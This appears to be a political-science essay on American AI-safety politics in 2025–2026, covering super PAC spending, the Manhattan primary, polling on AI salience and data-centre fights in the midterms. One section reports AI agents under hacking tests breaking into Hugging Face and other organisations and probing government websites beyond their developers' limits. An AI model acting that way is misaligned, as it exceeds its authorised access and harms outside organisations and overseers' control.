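Almost all Democrats opposed Trump's order seeking to limit state AI regulation. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, called it a "con job". When a draft circulated in November, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, accused the White House of shielding big corporations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Built In's *Trump’s Bid to Wipe Out State AI Laws Could Impact Your Job* names Ed Markey, Amy Klobuchar and Cory Booker among the Democratic senators who objected.

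Several Republican governors objected as well, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Spencer Cox of Utah wanted states to be able to protect children and families, and DeSantis said an executive order could not override state legislation (Michigan Public, 2025). These arguments are mostly about who should decide, like the British argument in 1997 over who should set interest rates. A Republican can defend Florida's right to regulate AI without wanting Florida to regulate the most powerful models.

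By the end of 2025, politicians were divided partly by party. Trump and most Republican leaders in Congress were on one side, and nearly all the Democrats who spoke up were on the other, joined by prominent Republicans. The United States had never had an elite consensus on AI safety beyond a general belief in 2023 that government should do something, and a practice of voluntary testing that survived the change of president. Politicians disagreed about binding rules from the start, mainly within the parties in 2023 and 2024, and then more along party lines once Trump took a side.

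### Money before voters

Leading the Future, a super PAC, began work in August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate vote. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's founders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it started with more than $100 million. By early 2026 it had raised $125 million, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

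They copied the method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that such a group builds up a very large fund, punishes candidates who want rules its donors dislike, and rewards friends in both parties. It needs to attack only a few politicians, because the others see what happens to them.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, a few months later to support stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

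Each network has separate committees for each party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans on Leading the Future's side, and Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans on Public First's. The donors evidently thought they could find allies and opponents on AI in either party. Their spending therefore produced contests within the parties, mostly in primaries, and gave voters little reason to associate one party with AI safety.

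Voters had not asked for this contest, and Kovacevich thinks each network was mainly sending a signal to politicians rather than to voters. A politician who promoted AI regulation without the industry's agreement could expect Leading the Future to attack them and Public First to help.

### The Manhattan primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and a former computer engineer. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Hochul signed it in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order. Bores was running for an open seat in Congress from Manhattan, and the primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice decide the race.

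The Verge Today (2026) reports that Bores and his campaign never planned to centre the race on AI safety, and that the feuding super PACs cast him as the AI safety candidate, a label he then used. According to Gizmodo (2026), he claimed in an article before the vote that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. Bores had an obvious interest in presenting himself as the exception, but the claim is plausible because a party has good reason to keep quiet about an issue that divides its members and donors.

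Sources differ on the amount of money. Newsday (2026) carried a figure from before the vote. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* summarises Federal Election Commission (FEC) data, which Sledge also used. NDTV Profit (2026) carries a post-election report with its own figures.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday | not given | over $7m | Leading the Future, before the vote |
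| Rogelberg | $19m | $8m | All pro-safety groups; Leading the Future |
| AInauten | $19.26m | $8.15m | Pro-Bores groups linked to Anthropic; Leading the Future |
| NDTV Profit | $15m | $8m | Public First; Leading the Future |
| Sledge | $21.3m for both sides together | | The two networks |

The sources agree on how much was spent against Bores but differ on how much was spent for him, probably because some include allied groups outside the Public First network. Gage names two such groups, one funded by the technology investor Chris Larsen and another with donors who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. By every count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future.

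The race was also very unusual. It accounted for 42 per cent of the $50.7 million that Sledge says the two networks spent on all the year's primaries. Rogelberg calls it the only election up to then in which both sides had fought over the same seat.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39.1. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both groups of donors that he would not take his cues from them. The two leading candidates in the country's most expensive AI contest both favoured strict rules for AI companies, which left voters no choice between them on AI safety.

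Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, told Axios that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The group did not claim the result as a win for lighter rules. Some of its advertisements had attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration authorities use. The subject was effective in a Democratic primary but unrelated to AI safety.

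Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. Polls just before the vote showed him level with Lasher. But about $19 million was also spent in Bores's favour, which would help any little-known candidate, and Lasher benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. With so much money on every side, nobody can isolate the effect of the attacks. The attacks did later lose the attackers a planned $25 million gift, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI employees objected.

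Primaries in Utah on the same day support the view that AI divides Republicans too. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state Senate primary. In a Republican primary for Congress, a challenger attacked Representative Blake Moore over a proposed data centre and lost. Voters in that race had a clearer choice than those in Manhattan, but it concerned land and water rather than AI safety.

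### Shared worry

American voters were less divided than their politicians. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polling projects that found similar agreement across parties.

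The near-equality was new. Among Democrats the figure had risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 in 2023 and 51 in 2025. Among Republicans it had fallen by nine points since 2023, which implies about 59 per cent that year. Republicans were the more worried party while Biden was promoting AI safety, and became less worried once Trump was promoting AI. Some of them may have been following him. If so, the parties may have been close in 2025 only because Democrats' worry was rising while Republicans' was falling, and the agreement may not last.

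Trust in regulators already differed by party in March 2025, when 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had more trust in the European Union, at 54 per cent compared with a third of Republicans. People who are equally worried about AI can still disagree about who should regulate it, and their answer probably depends on who is president.

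"AI in daily life" covers much more than AI safety, but other pollsters asked about more serious dangers. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that 69 per cent of Americans thought AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans, and 17 per cent thought mostly beneficial. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

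### Low priority

The same voters put AI far down their lists of issues. Gallup (2026) and AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) both used open questions, but AP-NORC let people list up to five problems for the government to work on. Jain's respondents gave their top two issues. Blue Rose used maxdiff, which asks people to choose between a few issues at a time and ranks all the issues by how often people choose each one.

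| Poll | Date | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | January to June 2026 | 1% named computers or technology in April, under 0.5% in other months |
| AP-NORC | December 2025 | Not among the ten most-named issues, the lowest of which had 13% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 6% put it in their top two |
| Blue Rose Research | Early 2026 | 29th of 39 issues |

Gallup had no separate category for AI, but so few people named any kind of technology that very few could have named AI safety. In June, 26 per cent named the government or poor leadership, and 14 per cent named the cost of living.

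Jain's poll shows the gap between concern and salience unusually clearly because it measures both in the same people. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two, so those who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to treat it as a priority.

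One explanation is that respondents did not mean what they said. Telling a pollster that extinction is likely has no consequences for the respondent, and some people may have been expressing a general dislike of AI. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Both explanations would also account for the low British figures, and neither depends on what the parties say.

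### Whether division raised attention

California politicians were openly divided over AI by the summer of 2024, and members of Congress were by May 2025. Any effect of these divisions on the public should have begun to appear by June 2026.

Public concern about AI rose little in the year to June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent of adults more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, two points more than a year earlier and 15 more than in 2021. The party figures imply that nearly all of the increase since 2021 had happened by 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and before the main political fights. The share of people naming AI in Gallup's open question did not change, although it is so close to zero that the poll could miss a small rise.

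Blue Rose's ranking is the best evidence for an effect. In it, AI had risen in importance over the previous year more than any other issue. A later edition, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), found the same, with AI ranked 30th of 40 issues. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses the work as a Democratic messaging document because the slides end by identifying the AI messages that most increase support for Democrats. ITIF, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, also has an interest. Its criticism applies more to the wording of questions about jobs and profits than to the ranking, which only compares AI with other issues.

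Public attention to AI rose after the division in Congress had begun, or at about the same time, so politicians could have caused the rise. But electricity prices also rose by 6.9 per cent in 2025 while data centres were spreading, and companies were blaming AI for hiring fewer young graduates. GZERO Media quotes the analyst Noah Daponte-Smith, who expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, making people more anxious about bills and work without dominating the campaign. On this account, attention to AI was rising for reasons that had little to do with AI safety or arguments among politicians.

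The Manhattan primary might have been a cleaner test, since voters there saw millions of dollars of advertising about one candidate and AI. National polls include too few of those voters to measure their views, because a sample of 1,200 people contains only about three residents from each of the 435 congressional districts.

The American record therefore gives little support to the prediction that public attention rises when a party breaks an agreement. It does not fully refute the prediction, which requires a party to campaign on the disagreement, because neither major party had done so nationally by June 2026. GZERO Media found that Democrats had not settled on a strategy, and Daponte-Smith was still watching for a politician who would do for AI what Trump had done for trade. The record shows only that two years of open disagreement, a near-unanimous Senate vote and about $50 million of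 campaign spending did not make AI a leading concern.

Abortion is a useful comparison, which Jain also makes in discussing the poll. The parties had been sharply opposed on abortion for decades, yet AP-NORC found that only 2 per cent of Americans named it as a priority in 2020. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Democrats campaigned on the issue in 2024. That December, 16 per cent named abortion or women's rights, but a year later the share had fallen to 4 per cent. Even a clear division between the parties had not kept attention high without an event that changed people's lives and an election in which a party campaigned on the issue.

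## The 2026 AI break-ins and the American midterm elections

By June 2026 American politicians had argued about AI for more than two years, but hardly any voters named it as an important issue. In July, AI systems under test broke into a real company's computers, and over the next ten weeks the leading developers stopped some of their own work. Americans voted on 3 November. If a crisis could make AI safety an election issue without help from the parties, this one had a good chance of doing so. AI mattered in the campaign mainly through arguments about data centres that had begun before the break-ins.

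### The break-ins and the pauses

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during faulty tests going back to April, and it disclosed another incident in September.

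In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and its outside hacking tests. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, after disclosing that its agents had also probed American government websites.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Four days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

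These incidents concerned AI safety in the narrow sense, since the systems had acted outside the limits their developers set. They were weaker as focusing events because they harmed organisations, so most people knew about them only from the news, and because the developers themselves supplied much of the explanation.

### How politicians responded

Donald Trump rejected new limits on AI in mid-September, saying that the only guardrail it needed was a strong, smart president. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he called warnings about AI a "hoax". He also argued that slowing down would help China.

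Not all Republicans followed him. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In Florida, Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants light regulation, spent over $2 million on advertisements for the Republican Byron Donalds, who won the governorship. NDTV Profit reports that Donalds nevertheless backed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

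OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, so the president was resisting regulation that one of the largest developers said it wanted. This made it harder for Democrats to present the dispute as one between the public and the industry, although many tried. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia connected AI safety to wealth in his victory speech, attacking technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction.

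### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

The accord resembles the promises that companies made to Joe Biden in 2023, with auditors added. It left decisions about training and release to the companies, which would hire experts to check those decisions. In Colin Hay's terms, the accord kept the issue in the private sphere just as senators, company executives and a former insider were pushing it towards the governmental one. The accord needed no vote in Congress, so no candidate had to take a side on it five weeks before the election.

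This looks like an attempt at depoliticisation, with two qualifications. Unlike Gordon Brown in 1997, the government was not giving up a power it had been using. Peter Burnham argued that ministers delegate to escape blame, but signing the document in person does not fit that aim well, because another break-in would now reflect on the president as well as on the companies.

So far the accord also fails the Sheffield test, because there is no sign that public opposition has declined. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, taken after the signing, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society. Voters on 3 November were no more favourable. But none of these polls asked about the accord, and five weeks is a short time to judge it.

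### What voters said mattered

Pollsters asked about the importance of AI in several ways in 2026, and the results range from 1 to 56 per cent.

Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list. One per cent put AI first and another 3 per cent put it second, while 46 per cent put the cost of living first or second.

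In October, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. Forty-four per cent said AI was very important, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh, but the exact rank means little because gun policy had 45 per cent and the size of the federal government 43.

In the NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

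| Question | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the biggest issue, then the second (Puck) | June | 1% put AI first, 4% first or second |
| Rate the importance of each issue to your vote (Pew Research Center) | October | 44% call AI very important |
| Rate how far it was a factor in your vote (NBC exit poll) | November | 56% crucial or major |
| Name the top issue facing the country (AP Voter Poll) | November | Most name the economy or the state of democracy |

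Campaigners are most likely to quote the 56 per cent figure, but it is the least useful for measuring attention to AI safety. Reports disagree about what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to data centres, The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refers to the share influenced by "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to AI data centres. On any of these readings, a voter angry about a building site and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

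Voters could also cite as many factors as they liked. About 90 per cent cited corruption, and about 90 per cent cited the cost of living, according to exit poll results from CBS News (2026). If 56 per cent cited AI and data centres and 90 per cent cited the cost of living, at least 46 per cent cited both (56 + 90 − 100). So at least four in five of those who cited AI and data centres also cited the cost of living.

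The CBS and NBC figures may also come from the same survey, in which case they don't independently confirm each other. In 2025, both networks and four other news organisations shared a single survey by the research company SSRS, according to CBS News.

When voters had to pick a single issue, AI was far from the top. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, named the economy or the state of democracy.

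No question in the table was asked both before and after July, so the results cannot show whether the break-ins raised attention. Navigator, a progressive polling project, reported that the share of people who chose AI as a priority rose from 7 to 21 per cent over a year. But that year includes months before July, and Blue Rose Research had found before the first break-in that AI was already gaining importance faster than any other issue. The break-ins may have sped up this rise or had no effect on it.

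### How many expected harm

Concern was high by every measure, though the figures vary here too. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) describes an NBC poll of registered voters from around the beginning of March, in which 57 per cent said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite.

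Most of the apparent ten-point rise over a summer of alarming news may come from the answer format. In March, 9 per cent of respondents chose neither side. If the exit poll recorded only the two answers, it should be compared with the March respondents who did choose, 63 per cent of whom thought the risks were greater (57 ÷ 91). That leaves a difference of about four points between two polls that worded the question differently and sampled different groups, registered voters in March and people who actually voted in the exit poll.

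The October figure of 57 per cent for ABC and the *Post* is lower than the exit poll's, but the October respondents said whether AI is bad for society, while the exit poll's respondents said whether they expected it to do harm. Some people presumably think AI is harmless now but will get worse. Together, the three polls support only the conclusion that a clear majority of Americans thought badly of AI both before and after the break-ins.

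The ABC poll also found that 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 per cent who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Majorities in every partisan group were worried about hacking, which was the danger closest to the summer's news. This is the best evidence that the break-ins affected what people feared, but it is only suggestive because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

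A third of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction. This does not show a rise from Jain's poll before the break-ins, in which 27 per cent thought extinction likely, because a person can see a high risk of something without thinking it likely.

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, so the poll is not evidence that loss of control had overtaken jobs as a worry. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

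### The gap between the parties' supporters

In mid-2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI in daily life, but by October 2026 they differed on most measures. Pew found that 54 per cent of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of those supporting Republicans. This 20-point gap was about as large as the one on immigration, which Republican supporters were more likely to call very important, and much smaller than the 51-point gap on climate and environmental policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

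This division predates the break-ins. In NBC's March poll, 56 per cent of Democrats viewed AI negatively, while Republicans were evenly split, with 33 per cent viewing it positively and 33 per cent negatively.

On the more extreme dangers, though, Republicans may have gone from being more worried than Democrats to being less worried. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll from around 1 March in which 52 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans were among the most concerned, at 58 per cent, as were very conservative voters, at 63 per cent. In the October ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

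Fear of being taken over is different from fear of being wiped out, and a religious conservative may well find a takeover easier to imagine. Still, the change is in the direction John Zaller's account of public opinion would predict if Republicans were listening to a president who called the warnings a hoax. If that is what happened, the cross-party worry that AI safety campaigners often mention is less secure than it was.

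### Data centres on the ballot

Candidates did campaign on their differences over data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin date the Democrats' agreement on the issue to about a year before the election, some eight months before the first break-in. Public opposition to data centres also rose, from 49 per cent early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer, according to Annenberg polls cited in PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

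In Ohio, Democrats attacked Senator Jon Husted for voting for tax breaks for data centre developers, and Sherrod Brown beat him. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make his state the centre of AI development but then announced a halt to new data centre permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only", promised a proper moratorium and won. Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who also ran partly on a moratorium, won the governorship of Georgia.

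Abbott's reversal resembles the competition over British climate policy in 2006, when neither party wanted to be the one that cared less. Trump remained an obstacle to a Republican retreat. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), he told Americans that they should refuse a data centre only if they wanted to live in squalor.

Voters also decided directly on local measures to restrict data centres. The Free Press Journal, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, counts 41 such measures in ten states, including 21 in Ohio. Voters approved 40 and rejected one, a proposal in Harwood, North Dakota, for extra review of industrial projects. Another tracker listed 33 measures as passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The totals differ partly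 because some results came in late. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes, and one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage.

Like the referendums on European treaties, these votes gave people a choice without going through a party. They show more clearly than any candidate's victory that voters disliked data centres. They are not a fair sample of the country, because a restriction is most likely to reach the ballot where residents already want one. But in the exit poll, 76 per cent of voters also opposed a new data centre in their own community, and Pew found that 61 per cent disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8 per cent liked such leaders.

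The effect on votes for Congress is less clear. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data centre, but most of them still voted Republican. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres, but voters were less concerned about them than about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

### What people had against them

Opposition to data centres would be evidence of concern about AI safety if people opposed them to slow down dangerous AI. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 adults in August, a month after the first break-in, to explain their views in their own words.

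| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise, appearance and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third reason could include AI safety, and it also covers people who dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs. One respondent in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone used it on a large scale. Even if half the group had meant something similar, they would make up 6 or 7 per cent of the sample.

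In other polls, too, people connect the issue to water and electricity more than to dangerous machines. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment in September, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Lori Lodes, who runs the campaign group Climate Power, said data centres had "defined affordability" for voters.

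One could object that people direct their fears about AI in general at data centres because these are almost the only part of it they can see. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres represent anxiety about being replaced as well as about rising prices. The CBS exit poll provides some evidence for this, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. British people seem to have focused their worries about Europe on immigration in a similar way before the 2016 referendum.

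The objection is reasonable, but the people Steinhauser describes are mostly worried about work and bills, so it connects data centres with jobs more than with AI safety. A local ban also does little to reduce the danger from AI, since a developer can build somewhere else. Promising moratoriums did not commit the politicians who won on them to any rule about testing or releasing advanced models.

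### Candidates with AI money behind them

The two networks campaigning on AI regulation did care about such rules, so their candidates' results might be more informative. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 won, with two of its races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures.

On those numbers, the opponents of strict rules did better, by 85 per cent to 59. But Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a strategy of backing winners, which buys goodwill and improves a group's success rate.

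White looked instead at the twelve competitive races where cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money and the result was known by the next morning. The groups' side lost nine of them. This is also weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns came from cryptocurrency groups and was spent against Brown in Ohio.

The clearest defeat for AI money was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's groups supported Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname tied Graham to an unpopular industry through its data centers rather than any danger from its models.

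Stan also cites a count by *Fortune* of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either network lost. This is the most informative result, because if voters had been rewarding candidates for strict positions on AI, Republicans supported by Public First should have done noticeably better than those supported by Leading the Future. Party seems to have mattered more than AI policy in races in Alabama and Colorado. In Alabama, Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary, and he lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour his party. In Colorado, the same network spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel beat the incumbent.

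The election did send some committed legislators to Washington. Rutinel helped create Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, also won a seat in the House. They know far more about AI regulation than most members, which may affect what Congress does even if few people voted for them for that reason.

Candidates backed by Leading the Future were also moving away from its position. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, asked for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. His side benefits if members believe this, but candidates were already acting as though it were true.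 Public worry can therefore change what politicians promise even when few people vote on it. It can also narrow voters' choice, because when both candidates want guardrails, voters learn little about how they differ.

### A vote on Trump

Aidan Yao, of the investment company Amundi, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. But CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the vote was clearly a referendum on Trump and that the economy had hurt his party.

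The polls support CBS. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters said they had voted for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten to express support. Pew Research Center (2026) had found nearly the same thing between 6 and 12 July, days before Hugging Face disclosed the first break-in. In that survey, 42 per cent of registered voters thought of their vote as against Trump and 22 per cent as for him. The questions differ slightly, but the summer's events do not appear to have changed how much Trump mattered to voters' decisions.

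People under 30 were among the most hostile to AI in the ABC poll, with 65 per cent calling it bad for society. About seven in ten young voters supported Democrats, after splitting roughly evenly between the parties in 2024. But most of them also told the AP that they were voting against Trump, so their shift may not have been about AI, and they made up only about one voter in ten.

Voters' views of AI and of Trump were not entirely separate. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and some of them may have opposed him partly for that reason. Talking Points Memo's survey researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats for the House and Senate, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres may therefore have had a small effect on voting. But people who had already turned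 against the president may instead have adopted his opponents' view of data centres, and a single survey in August cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Which party voters trusted

Neither party had won voters' confidence on AI before the summer. In the March NBC poll, 20 per cent thought Republicans would handle it better and 19 per cent thought Democrats would. Thirty-three per cent said neither was doing a good job, and 24 per cent said they were about the same. Bill McInturff, one of the pollsters, called the issue "up for grabs".

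Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* gives a different impression for April, when 51 per cent preferred Democrats and 46 per cent Republicans. Those answers add up to 97 per cent, so the question probably did not offer "neither" and measured which way people lean when they have to choose. The Democrats' lead was within the margin of error.

By October the break-ins, the pauses and the accord had given voters much more to judge the parties on. But AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, even though two thirds disapproved of Trump's record on it.

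Even the five-point lead that Fox found would have won the Democrats few votes. Suppose a campaign on AI safety persuaded 3 per cent of voters to decide on that issue. If those voters had been evenly split between the parties and now favoured the Democrats by five points, the party's overall margin would grow by 0.15 percentage points. The Democrats could gain far more by campaigning on prices or the president, and by talking about data centres they could address AI and electricity bills together.

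## Whether AI safety should be kept out of party politics

By the end of the midterm campaign, even some candidates backed by opponents of strict rules were calling for AI guardrails, though few people had based their vote on AI safety. Supporters of strict rules disagree about what to do next. Some want parties to fight elections over AI safety, as they did over data centres. Others would rather have experts, companies and a few legislators from each party settle the issue before most voters take an interest.

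Keeping an issue out of party politics can mean keeping public attention low or stopping the parties from taking opposite sides. One can happen without the other. Covid-19 had enormous attention in early 2020, before the parties' positions hardened, while European parties disagree about AI and work but seldom discuss it. People can therefore argue for avoiding party division without arguing for keeping the public uninterested.

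### The argument for low attention

The AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that some parts of AI policy should get little public attention. He expects that once many voters care about AI, they will blame it for whatever already angers them, including unemployment that has other causes, and politicians will fit it into their existing campaigns. Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporations, became an advocate of pausing AI, and Josh Hawley moved from attacking social media companies to attacking AI developers. Support for AI rules would then depend more on the economy than on how dangerous the systems are.

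He also thinks rules for the most advanced models are valuable only if precise. A clumsy law might lead companies to use their best systems only inside their own laboratories, where the public would have less influence over them. Treaties need negotiators who can make concessions without having to satisfy a movement at home.

Leicht doesn't want every AI issue kept out of public debate, because he accepts that large payments to people who lose their jobs to AI would never pass without public pressure. Pressure is also good at blocking legislation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, after a campaign that included both Nashville musicians and people who fear AI could cause human extinction. These groups only had to agree on opposing the ban, and they have since struggled to agree on what they want instead.

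These are mostly predictions, but the midterms provide some evidence for the first. AI's unpopularity helped candidates who promised to halt data centres, a policy that would do little to prevent misuse or loss of control.

The evidence that public attention makes laws less precise is weaker. Britain's Climate Change Act was a precise law that followed a mass campaign, but Friends of the Earth had its demand ready before the parties began to compete. Similarly, Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills for fourteen years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Public attention seems more likely to produce a precise law if someone has already worked out what the law should contain.

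Leicht partly agrees, since he advises preparing policies that politicians can adopt once an issue becomes prominent. Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* also recommends drafting regulations in advance, in case an incident makes them politically possible. She would try to increase political interest in the meantime, whereas Leicht would try to delay it.

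### Whether Congress works better unwatched

Delay only helps if legislators can reach agreements while few people are watching. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021 that they can, and called this "Secret Congress". When a well-known bill passes with votes from both parties, the president gets much of the credit, so members of the other party have a reason to block it. Nobody sees an obscure bill as a victory for the president, so they can support it freely.

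Their examples include a rewrite of federal schools policy, tougher rules on shell companies and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. They advise campaigners to educate congressional staff and find sponsors in both parties instead of building a mass movement.

They cite the political scientist Frances Lee, whose *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) studied partisanship in the Senate from 1981 to 2004. Lee found that the parties were systematically farther apart on items on the president's agenda, even after allowing for the subject of the issues. Similarly, Grossmann's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking* reports John Lovett's finding that news coverage draws more ordinary members into a bill, which makes the bill harder for leaders to pass.

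Lee's result is good evidence about presidents but weaker evidence about public attention, because a president can divide the parties over a subject that few voters follow, as Trump did with state AI laws. The result therefore supports keeping the president away from AI safety more than keeping the public away. It is late to keep presidents away, since Biden and Trump have both taken personal positions on AI safety.

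Lee's later work with James Curry, *Non-Party Government*, does not fit the thesis well. It examines votes on laws that Congress passed between 1973 and 2016. On landmark laws, which are seldom obscure, an average of 66 per cent of House minority-party members voted in favour. The average fell below half in only two of the 22 Congresses.

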